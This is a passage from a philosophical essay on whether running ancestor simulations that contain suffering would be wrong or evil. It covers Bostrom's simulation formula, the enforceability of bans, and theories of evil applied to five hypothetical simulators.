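Cooperation doesn't guarantee kindness to outsiders. The crew of a slave ship had to cooperate closely, and so did the merchants, insurers and shipbuilders who sent it out. Simulated people would be even easier to exclude than foreigners, because they would have nothing to trade and no way to fight back.

Animals are in a similar position today, and their treatment gives mixed support to Facal's trend. The societies that passed laws against animal cruelty also developed factory farming, which now kills tens of billions of animals a year. A civilisation could also debate the rights of simulated people while running a great many painful simulations.

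Facal's evidence also comes from a single species, and much of it covers only the last 300 years or so, about a thousandth of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. Even if the trend is real, it may depend on human psychology, or on wealth and political institutions that another civilisation might not have. The evidence is some reason to expect our descendants to be kinder than we are, but a much weaker reason to expect every civilisation that builds large computers to be kind.

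Kind simulators might still allow some suffering. In *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, the blogger Philosophy Bear imagines a simulator with a limited research budget who makes sure every life in her simulation is worth living, but who would lose her funding if she simulated only bliss. In another example, the simulators create less happy lives only after running out of sufficiently varied happy ones, and they add a pleasant afterlife. These simulators may be making a moral mistake, but they care about the people they create.

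A further difficulty concerns ancestor simulations, which Facal treats as a technicality. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 worlds are simulations, matching the figure of about 20% that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to Bostrom. Suppose also that only 20 of those simulations contain suffering like ours, while all 800 unsimulated worlds do. Someone who sees such suffering should then put the chance that she is simulated at 20 in 820, or about 2.4%. But if all 200 are ancestor simulations, they all contain such suffering, because they copy a history that did. The chance then stays at 20%, because seeing the suffering is not evidence either way.

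The question of ancestor simulations therefore depends on how many civilisations run them. Even if kind civilisations run none, less kind ones could still run a great many.

### How strict a ban would have to be

Bostrom's formula shows how few simulators it would take. Let *m* be the share of civilisations at the present human level that reach a posthuman stage, *s* the share of those in which somebody runs ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number of histories that each of these simulating civilisations runs. Of all people with human-type experiences, the share who are simulated is:

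(*m* × *s* × *N*) / (*m* × *s* × *N* + 1)

The product *m* × *s* × *N* is the average number of simulated histories for every original one, and the 1 stands for the original. The formula assumes that simulated and original histories contain the same number of people on average. If one civilisation in ten matures and each simulating civilisation runs a million histories, the results are:

| Mature civilisations that simulate | Simulated histories per original history | Share of people who are simulated |
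|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |

So even if 9,999 out of 10,000 mature civilisations refuse, about 91% of people with lives like ours are simulated. A million histories is also a modest number, since on Bostrom's figures a planet-sized computer could run at least ten million every second. If each simulating civilisation used one such computer for a day, the simulated share would exceed 1% if more than about one mature civilisation in nine trillion ran simulations.

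These figures also weaken Facal's reply about the lone malevolent simulator. He assumes that this person would have to simulate an entire universe, but Bostrom's simulators need to simulate only the minds and whatever those minds notice. A person with a millionth of a planet-sized computer could run all of human history in about a tenth of a second. Facal also says earlier in the paper that advanced civilisations might not be able to enforce a ban on simulations.

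Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, doubts that there would ever be a lasting ban on simulating conscious lives. Some people might want one for a selfish reason, to be more confident that their own lives were not simulated, but he expects the public and powerful companies to oppose it because they would want ever more lifelike entertainment. Most people would not take the danger seriously until they had tried the technology, and by then billions of simulations would already exist. The ban would also have to last indefinitely, and nobody could be sure that later generations would keep it.

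A ban on creating sufferers might be more popular than the one Dainton describes, because people could still take virtual holidays in the past by themselves. But it would also have to last. Suppose each of a civilisation's ten billion members has a one in a trillion chance per year of secretly running a banned simulation. On average, someone would run one once a century, or about 10,000 times in a million years.

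Fear of being shut down might restrain a civilisation more than conscience does. Greene (2018) argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that running ancestor simulations could bring this about. People who are about to run such simulations have strong evidence that they are simulated too, and their simulators' computer would have to run the new simulations as well. Programmers today usually stop a program that uses too much of a computer's resources, and simulators might do the same. Philosophy Bear gives a related reason for restraint. If our simulators have values like ours, then our mistreating simulated people is evidence that they are willing to mistreat us.

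In his notes to *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom replies to a paper that uses Greene's argument to predict that civilisations will abstain from running simulations. He points out that most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of civilisations care more about simulating than about being shut down, or if some of their members occasionally break the rules. In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) thinks a future society would very likely overcome any ethical and legal obstacles.

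A ban on ancestor simulations could do a lot of good even if some people broke it, as laws against murder do. If it prevented 99% of these simulations, it would prevent about 99% of the suffering in them, even if most people with human lives were still simulated.

### Searle on regulation and survival

Searle responds to Bostrom's doubt about enforcement by arguing that a society unable to stop rogue members from running simulations would also be unable to control its destructive technologies. He gives nuclear and biological weapons as present-day examples. Societies that could not enforce a ban would therefore tend to destroy themselves. He adds that a society willing to create so much suffering for any reason except its own survival might lack the moral limits it needed to last.

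If Searle is right, the civilisations that survive are mostly those with very strong control over technology, which could make a nearly perfect ban more likely than it seems today. A single engineered virus might destroy a civilisation, so the survivors might have had to watch every laboratory and computer closely. They could use the same surveillance to find illegal simulations, but also to oppress their citizens.

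But a society may control weapons and still neglect simulations, because a virus threatens the people who make the laws, while a simulation hurts only the people inside it. A simulation may also leave no trace outside except heavy electricity use. A badly regulated civilisation could do enormous harm in a short time, because a planet-sized computer works so fast.

Pearce gives another reason to doubt that careless civilisations would die out. He expects humans to settle other worlds within a century or two, after which no war or epidemic on Earth could kill everyone. If so, a civilisation could survive many disasters without learning to control its members. A ban on such simulations would also be harder to enforce across several planets, because an inspector might need years to reach a distant colony and one could finish in seconds.

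### Simulators who know better

Searle's charge applies differently depending on why a civilisation has escaped pain. If its members abolished pain because they hated suffering, anyone who simulated suffering people would probably be a rogue who knew that nearly everyone around him condemned it. If they only wanted to be comfortable themselves, many of them might run such simulations without thinking much about the people inside.

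Even if Pearce and Facal are right that advanced civilisations would refuse to create simulated humans who suffer and die, creating them would be no less wrong. Releasing smallpox in every city in the world would be evil, although nobody has done it. Pearce expects posthumans to refuse because he thinks recreating the worst of history would be abhorrent, so he and Searle largely agree about the morality of doing so.

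Advanced civilisations can do evil things, so creating these simulations could be evil even if such civilisations often did it. Some of the wealthiest and most technically advanced societies of the eighteenth century took part in the Atlantic slave trade. It was legal, and many respectable people invested in it.

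## What makes an act evil and not only wrong

Telling a small lie to one's wife is wrong, but hardly anyone would call it evil, whereas torturing a child for fun is evil. Philosophers who study the narrow sense of the word try to explain the difference. Nearly all of them think that an evil act must be wrong, and they agree that the agent must be morally responsible for it. Some think that what the victims suffer also helps make an act evil, others think the wrongdoer's state of mind does, and others think both do.

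### What the victims suffer

Claudia Card defines evil as "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harm, produced by inexcusable wrongs". For her, a harm is intolerable if it makes life not worth living from the point of view of the person living it. Severe pain can do this, as can a lack of food, clean drinking water or human company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Card deliberately leaves out motives because she cares more about relieving victims than about understanding the people who hurt them. If a landlord starves one family because he hates them and another because he wants their field, both families suffer the same evil.

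*A Conception of Evil* (Formosa, 2008) gives an example that seems to count against Card's definition of evil. Dave, who normally never drinks, hears that his closest friend has died. He gets very drunk and drives home so erratically that another car swerves into a tree, killing a family of five. The next day he is full of remorse. Dave could have foreseen a fatal crash and had no excuse for driving, so his act seems to fit Card's definition, but Formosa thinks it was very wrong and not evil. Card's defenders could reply that "evil" describes what happened to the family, not what sort of man Dave is, but then the word no longer expresses the harshest condemnation of what he did.

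Formosa (2013) therefore looks at both the victim and the wrongdoer. *Evils, Wrongs and Dignity* defines an evil act as one that inflicts what would normally be a very significant harm, which might kill the victim or, like the trauma that often follows torture or rape, badly damage her ability to run her own life. The word "normally" covers unusual cases. If a torturer does the same things to a hundred people and one of them recovers completely, what he did to her was still evil. People then have to judge whether the wrongdoer acted very badly, considering how deliberate the act was, how reprehensible his motive was and how gratuitous the harm was. None of these factors is necessary or sufficient by itself, and Formosa gives no rule for weighing them.

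John Kekes also combines harm and motive. On his theory, an evil act has a malevolent motive, causes serious and excessive harm, and has no acceptable excuse. Harm is excessive if it goes beyond what the wrongdoer needed to achieve his goal. Formosa objects that if someone's goal is to destroy humanity by any means available, no amount of killing would count as excessive. Simulators who want a perfectly accurate history could likewise claim that none of the suffering they cause is excessive, because an accurate history has to include all of it.

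### What the wrongdoer has in mind

Hillel Steiner has the simplest theory, that evil acts are "wrong acts that are pleasurable for their doer". It fits sadists well. But a person can enjoy telling a white lie, which isn't evil, and a serial killer can do evil without enjoying it.

Marcus Singer (2004) argues that an evil act requires an evil motive, which he describes as the motive to do something horrendously wrong that causes immense suffering. He denies that anyone can do evil by accident or through thoughtlessness. Hannah Arendt came to a different view after reporting on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps. She found him "terrifyingly normal" and attributed his crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness". But Eichmann knew where the trains were going, so he failed to think about what he knew rather than failing to find out.

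Other philosophers think an evildoer lacks something that would restrain a decent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Eve Garrard's theory with Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. The child's need is so urgent that a decent person gives no weight at all to keeping his clothes clean. A man who lets the child drown to protect his suit instead gives no weight to the child's need. Garrard calls this silencing, and she thinks it makes an act evil. Adam Morton thinks an evildoer has learned a way of making decisions that takes him past the barriers that should stop him from harming or humiliating people. Laurence Thomas thinks an evildoer's moral feelings fail to hold him back as they normally would, and that he either delights in the harm or hates his victims.

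Garrard's theory has trouble with a man who hesitates at the pond because the child's need moves him slightly, but not enough to make him wet his suit. He has not completely silenced that need, so by her definition he has not done evil, even though he has let a child drown for the sake of a suit. Formosa raises a different problem. A sadist who tortures people because he enjoys their screams listens for those screams, so he does not seem to have silenced them. Garrard could reply that the sadist hears the screams but does not count them as a reason to stop.

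Todd Calder's theory covers the sadist and both men at the pond. He thinks an evildoer wants a victim to suffer significant harm, or wants something that can't happen without that harm, for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if achieving it along with the harm would be no better than giving up the goal and avoiding the harm.

### Extremely wrong or a different kind of wrong

Luke Russell thinks an evil act is just an extremely wrong one. He defines evil acts as culpably wrong and connected to extreme harm, because they produce it, contribute to it, aim at it or show appreciation of it (quoted in Łukomska, 2022, *Moral Evil as a "Thick" Ethical Concept*). Wilby (2022), in *The Thin Moral Concept of Evil*, also thinks evil is a matter of degree and finds some support for this in grammar. People say "absolutely evil" rather than "very evil", which suggests that the word already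 marks the end of a scale. Wilby thinks "evil" strengthens "bad" and "wrong" as "huge" strengthens "big", without describing anything new.

Garrard and McNaughton reject this view, which they call assimilationism. They think evil is a property distinct from even extreme wrongness. Łukomska points out that even silencing could be a matter of degree, since it often happens gradually. A slave trader, for instance, might be a little less troubled by his captives' suffering on each voyage until it no longer troubled him at all.

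Calder thinks two concepts differ in kind if they don't share all their essential properties. By this test evil differs in kind from wrongdoing, because only evil requires an intention to cause significant harm. Someone who cheats in an exam may intend no harm. Hallie Liberto and Fred Harrington suggest that concepts can also differ in what determines their degree. Altruism and heroism both involve doing something for others at some sacrifice or risk to oneself, but an act is more altruistic the more it is done for the sake of others, and more heroic the greater the sacrifice or risk. Similarly, on Card's theory, an act might be more evil the more harm it does, while how wrong it is depends on other things.

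This dispute affects what a critic has to prove to show that simulators are evil. If evil is extreme wrongness, anything that makes the simulation worse, such as more victims or a more trivial purpose, brings it closer to being evil. If evil is a different kind of wrong, it isn't enough to show that a simulator caused a billion terrible deaths for no good reason. The critic would also have to show that he enjoyed the deaths or didn't care about them at all.

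Formosa thinks nobody should assume in advance that evil acts differ from very wrong ones. He suggests that people may refuse to call Hitler's crimes "very wrong" because the phrase sounds disrespectful to the victims, not because it is inaccurate.

### Five simulators who run the same history

Imagine that five people each run the same ancestor simulation of fourteenth-century Europe, in which a great many conscious people die of plague:

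- The sadist enjoys watching them die.
- The entertainer sells tickets. He uses conscious people because convincing characters who feel nothing would cost more to design.
- The historian wants an accurate record of the century and is sorry about the pain.
- The careless hobbyist likes castles and never asks whether anyone in the program can feel, although most people would have wondered.
- The resurrector believes that running these lives is the only way to recover the minds of the dead, and has arranged a long and happy afterlife for everyone.

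The table shows what each theory probably implies about each of them, assuming that the first four act wrongly. It leaves open whether the resurrector does.

| Theory | Sadist | Entertainer | Historian | Careless hobbyist | Resurrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell: extreme, culpable wrong | Evil | Evil | Evil if the research is trivial | Depends how careless he was | Not evil if he has a good enough reason |
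| Card: foreseeable, intolerable, inexcusable harm | Evil | Evil | Evil | Evil | Not evil if he has a good enough reason |
| Kekes: malevolence and excessive harm | Evil | Probably not evil | Not evil | Not evil | Not evil |
| Formosa: significant harm by someone acting very badly | Evil | Probably evil | Could go either way | Probably not evil | Probably not evil |
| Steiner: pleasure in a wrong act | Evil | Evil if he enjoys it | Evil if he enjoys it | Evil if he enjoys it | Evil if it is wrong and he enjoys it |
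| Garrard: reasons against the act silenced | Disputed | Evil if the pain counts for nothing with him | Not evil if the pain counts at all | Unclear | Not evil |
| Morton: missing barriers | Evil | Evil | Evil if he has trained himself to ignore the pain | Probably not evil | Probably not evil |
| Calder: harm wanted for an unworthy goal | Evil | Evil | Depends on the goal | Not evil unless he deceived himself | Not evil if the outcome is better |

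The sadist is the easiest case, although critics of Garrard would say that his act is not evil under her theory. The entertainer's motive is ordinary greed. *A Conception of Evil* points out that greed can lead one person to steal a small sum from a rich man and another to torture hundreds of children for ransom, and that only the torture is evil. The entertainer's crime is much closer to the torture. Kekes would have difficulty condemning the entertainer, who bears the simulated people no ill will. But, as Formosa notes, Kekes's own examples of evildoers include people who acted from ambition or boredom, so Kekes may have to relax his requirement of malevolence.

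Suppose one of the entertainer's customers buys a ticket because he likes to see real agony, and the show would have gone on without him. Russell's definition covers him, since enjoying extreme harm is a way of appreciating it. Calder has argued more recently that an evildoer must be close to the victim or the harm, whether socially, physically or through what he does, and that anyone further away is at most complicit in evil. That might be true of the customer, but the entertainer is close to the harm because he started the program.

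The hobbyist is more like Dave than Eichmann, because he doesn't know that anyone is suffering. Under Steiner's definition he counts as evil if he enjoys running the program, but it seems odd to condemn him so harshly for enjoying castles. If Steiner meant that an evildoer enjoys the wrongness itself, the hobbyist is not evil.

The hobbyist's ignorance excuses him only if he is not to blame for it. A man who shoots into bushes has a good excuse if he had no reason to think anyone was there, but not if he had just heard a cough. People can keep themselves ignorant by not thinking about a question or by failing to make obvious enquiries. If the hobbyist skips a page of the manual headed "Can they feel?" because he suspects the answer, he is deceiving himself. Calder's account of evil desires would then judge him by what he would have believed if he had been honest with himself.

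The resurrector's best defence comes from Marcus Singer, who says that nothing really necessary can be evil. But the resurrector may be mistaken about the necessity, and sincere belief is not always an excuse. Formosa argues that Hitler's acts would have been evil even if Hitler had genuinely believed they were right. Hitler would have reached that belief by rationalising his hatred, though, while the resurrector may just be wrong about how to recover a mind. We should judge the resurrector more harshly if he avoided checking because he feared having to give up the project.

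### What the historian wants

It is hard to say whether the historian intends the suffering or only foresees it. A dentist foresees that drilling will hurt but would be glad if it didn't, while a scientist who studies how people respond to pain needs his subjects to feel it. We can find out which of them the historian resembles by asking how he would feel if he learned that the simulated people had felt nothing, even though every funeral and revolt had happened in the same way.

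If he studies wages, he would be relieved to learn that the simulated people did not suffer. But if he wants to re-create the fourteenth century accurately, he would have to regard the simulation as a failure, because the fear and pain of 1348 were part of that century. He then intends the pain much as a forger intends the cracks in a copy of an old painting. The forger may think the cracks are ugly, but he puts them in because the original has them.

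Formosa holds that a person can be an evildoer without aiming at harm. He compares an SS camp guard who tortured prisoners with a bureaucrat like Eichmann, who aimed only to organise the transports efficiently but knew what awaited the passengers. Formosa thinks we might judge both to be evildoers. The historian also knows what awaits the people in his simulation. Unlike Eichmann, he is sorry about it, but his regret means little if he never tried to find out whether a less painful simulation would have answered his questions.

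The distinction between intending and foreseeing matters less on Calder's theory. Even if the historian doesn't want the suffering itself, he wants to simulate a century accurately, with fully simulated minds, and he can't do that without the suffering. Whether he does evil then depends on whether his goal is unworthy.

The answer depends on what he would do instead. In the earlier example with twenty simulated people, total welfare was 146 with the ancestor simulation and 250 with the gentler world. If he would otherwise run nothing, the simulated people's happiness makes the ancestor simulation the better outcome even if the research is worthless. If he would otherwise run the gentler world, the research would have to be worth more than 104 for the ancestor simulation to be better.

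The gentler world seems the right comparison whenever the historian could have run it just as easily. A man who founds an orphanage and beats the orphans can't defend the beatings by saying the children would be worse off on the street, because he could have founded the orphanage without beating them. The historian can reply that without the pain he would have no fourteenth century to study, so the question is again how much his research is worth. Searle's simulators, who act out of idle curiosity, are like a historian whose research matters to nobody.

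Morton's theory gives a different reason to worry about the historian. If he was trained to call dying people "data points" and think no further about them, he has learned a way past the barriers that should have stopped him. He could then never consider their pain while working, even if he feels sorry about it at home.

### How bad the lives are, and how many

Most people in the fourteenth century probably thought their lives were worth living, despite bad teeth and the deaths of their children. Many of them lacked clean drinking water, and Card gives this lack as an example of an intolerable harm. But her test goes by the person's own point of view, and someone who has always drunk from a muddy river is unlikely to think that this makes their life worthless.

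The test is harder to apply to babies. A baby who lives for three days in pain has no opinion about whether its life is worth living, so somebody would have to judge on its behalf. Three days of little but pain would probably count as intolerable. How these lives are judged matters because so many children in the past died in their first year.

It also matters whether the test covers a whole life or part of one. A woman who survives the plague may have found her week of illness unbearable and still be glad to have lived. But torturing a man for a week surely does him intolerable harm, even if he recovers and has a good life afterwards. One terrible week therefore seems to be enough to meet the test, and a large share of simulated people would have at least one.

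Under Card's theory, one foreseeable victim of intolerable suffering is enough to make creating the simulation evil if the simulators have no excuse. If the simulation contains ten million people and one in a thousand has an intolerable life, there are 10,000 such victims, even if the other lives are tolerable.

Parents as a group can also foresee that some of their children will suffer terribly, but they usually have an excuse, because they have no painless alternative. Card nevertheless calls marriage and motherhood evil institutions because she thinks their normal operation foreseeably leads to domestic abuse. Calder objects that a practice is evil only if intolerable harm is essential to it, as it is to genocide but not to marriage. His objection helps parents more than simulators, because families can exist without abuse, but a faithful simulation of the fourteenth century has to include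 the plague.

The number of victims can't make an act evil if each of them suffers only slightly. Formosa imagines a choice between three options. Eating cake produces one unit of happiness, crashing a popular website reduces the happiness of a billion people by one unit each, and horribly torturing an innocent person reduces happiness by a million units. Under a simple utilitarian theory, an act might be evil if it comes close to producing the most unhappiness possible. On that theory, crashing the website is evil and the torture is not, which Formosa finds implausible. By the same reasoning, creating a simulation in which a hundred billion people had mild toothache would not be evil, even though the total amount of pain would be huge.

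The simple utilitarian theory also gives a strange result for the historian. If his computer could run a virtual hell as well, the plague would be far from the worst thing he could have chosen, so by this theory running the plague would not be evil. But having a hell available shouldn't make his choice look better.

The number of victims matters more once the harm is severe. People rightly judge the murder of a whole population more harshly than a single murder. But if Dave had killed fifty people in a bus instead of five in a car, he still wouldn't have been malicious or indifferent to their lives. Scale does affect how careful someone should be, so the hobbyist has much more reason to check whether his program contains conscious people than he would if it could contain only one. Matthew Kramer counts recklessness, alongside sadism and heartlessness, as a motive for evil, and someone who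 risks millions of painful deaths because he is too lazy to read the manual may well be reckless enough for his act to be evil.

### Bringing pain back

Searle's simulators belong to a civilisation that has escaped pain, so they bring pain back rather than add to what already exists. A simulated woman dying of plague suffers just as much as she would if their civilisation still had pain. If bringing pain back is worse than adding to it, the reason must be something about the simulators or the world outside the simulation.

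One difference may be what the simulators know. A civilisation that has abolished pain presumably studied it and thought it bad enough to abolish, so its members can't say that they took pain for granted. This counts against them on Formosa's theory, in which an act is more likely to be evil if the wrongdoer had accurate knowledge and thought carefully about what he was doing. But only the people who abolished pain would certainly know it well. Their descendants might have only read about it, in which case a torturer today, who has felt pain, knows more about it than they do.

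The simulators also can't say that pain is an unavoidable part of life. That makes the harm harder to excuse on Card's theory, more gratuitous on Formosa's and probably more wrong on Russell's. It also counts against them on Calder's theory, because a gentler world is a real alternative. This depends on their ability to create people without pain, not on whether they have abolished pain themselves.

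The remaining difference is that they undo an achievement. Suppose a man who is curious about polio infects ten children with it in a country that got rid of the disease after decades of vaccination. Another man infects ten children in a country where thousands still catch it every year. The twenty children suffer equally, but the first man has also put other children at risk and spoiled the work of everyone who got rid of the disease.

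Simulated pain can't spread like polio. People outside the simulation remain free of pain and keep everything their ancestors worked for, so the simulators undo much less of that achievement than the man who brings back polio. But the simulators do end the time when nobody anywhere was in pain, and they may make it easier for others to run similar simulations.

Card's theory concerns what each victim suffers and gives the first victim's pain no extra weight for coming first. Some people might value a world without pain so highly that they think its first pain is much worse than any later one. But the thousandth victim's pain would then count for less than the first victim's because 999 other people had already suffered, and she could reasonably say that this has nothing to do with how much she matters.

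Breaking his civilisation's vow never to bring back pain could matter more if the simulator does it in order to break the vow. Roy Perrett thinks a person does evil when he does wrong because it is wrong. A simulator who brought pain back because of the vow would fit this theory, and Formosa could also count his defiance as an especially reprehensible motive. A simulator who is idly curious has no such motive, so breaking the vow adds little beyond the fact that he knew what he was doing and had no excuse.

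### Torturing a robot

Stephen de Wijze argues that an evil act need not harm anyone. He thinks it is evil, for example, to torture and kill a lifelike robot while knowing that it is not conscious. A sadist could do the same to the characters in an ancestor simulation where none are conscious. If de Wijze is right, running a simulation could be evil even if no computer can ever produce conscious experience.

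One reply is that the sadist does nothing evil because nobody suffers. Another, which explains why his behaviour is so disturbing, is that he shows an evil character without performing an evil act. He would be glad if the screams were real, whereas most people who shoot characters in a video game would be horrified to learn that the characters had felt pain. This criticism applies only to someone who enjoys the idea of agony, and a historian who knowingly used non-conscious characters would have done nothing wrong.

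But a sadist who wrongly believes his characters can feel is like someone who tries to detonate a bomb in a crowded room but is stopped by the police. Russell, Kramer and Formosa think such an attempt can be evil even though it fails, while Calder thinks it shows only an evil character. Most people would probably side with the first three, since the bomber made the same choice as he would have if the bomb had gone off. They could call the sadist's act evil for the same reason. Seriously risking harm can also be evil, so if a simulator thinks there is a one in ten chance that his characters are conscious, his act could be evil even if they turn out to feel nothing.

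### Stopping at "wrong"

Some philosophers think we should stop using the word "evil" and call the worst acts extremely wrong instead. Philip Cole thinks the word explains nothing. He discusses two ten-year-old boys who tortured and murdered a two-year-old, James Bulger, although other boys with similar backgrounds do little harm. Cole thinks calling the murder evil means only that dark forces were at work or that nobody knows why the boys did it. Calling the people who run a simulation evil would similarly not explain why they ran it.

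Sceptics also argue that the word is dangerous. When President George W. Bush called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil", he probably made peaceful relations with them less likely. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a history of evil, Chignell (2019) describes two worries that the philosopher Karl Jaspers raised in letters to Arendt in the 1940s. The word can make wrongdoers seem so exotic that they become hard to condemn morally, and it can encourage people to treat everyone connected with a crime as contaminated. If people called ancestor simulations evil, they might picture the makers as demons and never ask how ordinary, clever people could come to create them. They might also turn on researchers who emulate brains to study epilepsy.

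Card replies that if the risk of abuse justified giving up a moral concept, people would have to give up "right" and "wrong" too. She also suspects that some sceptics would rather question other people's motives for using the word than do the harder work of understanding and preventing evil. A sceptic can answer that "evil" is more dangerous than "wrong" because it is harsher and less clear. Someone who hears that the historian is evil will probably assume that he enjoys making others suffer, although what he does would be evil under Card's theory even if he hated their suffering.

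Garrard replies that "evil" explains at least as much as "wrong" does, and that it can be worth keeping as a description even if it explains nothing. She adds that if evil acts come from a particular state of mind, calling an act evil helps explain why the person did it and why other people react with horror. This last reply depends on her theory or one like it. On Card's theory, we could learn that all four wrongdoers had done evil without learning which one was the sadist.

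A critic of simulators can usually do without the word "evil". She can say that they knowingly made millions of people suffer, that they could have avoided it and that they did it for amusement. Daniel Haybron would say this leaves something out, because the worst acts are not adequately described as "wrong", however many times "very" is put in front of it. Marcus Singer agrees that people need the word "evil" but wants them to use it carefully, since political opponents have applied it to Presidents Washington, Roosevelt and Reagan. He uses it only where he thinks there can be no reasonable doubt. By that standard the sadist is evil, but it would be too early to call the historian evil.
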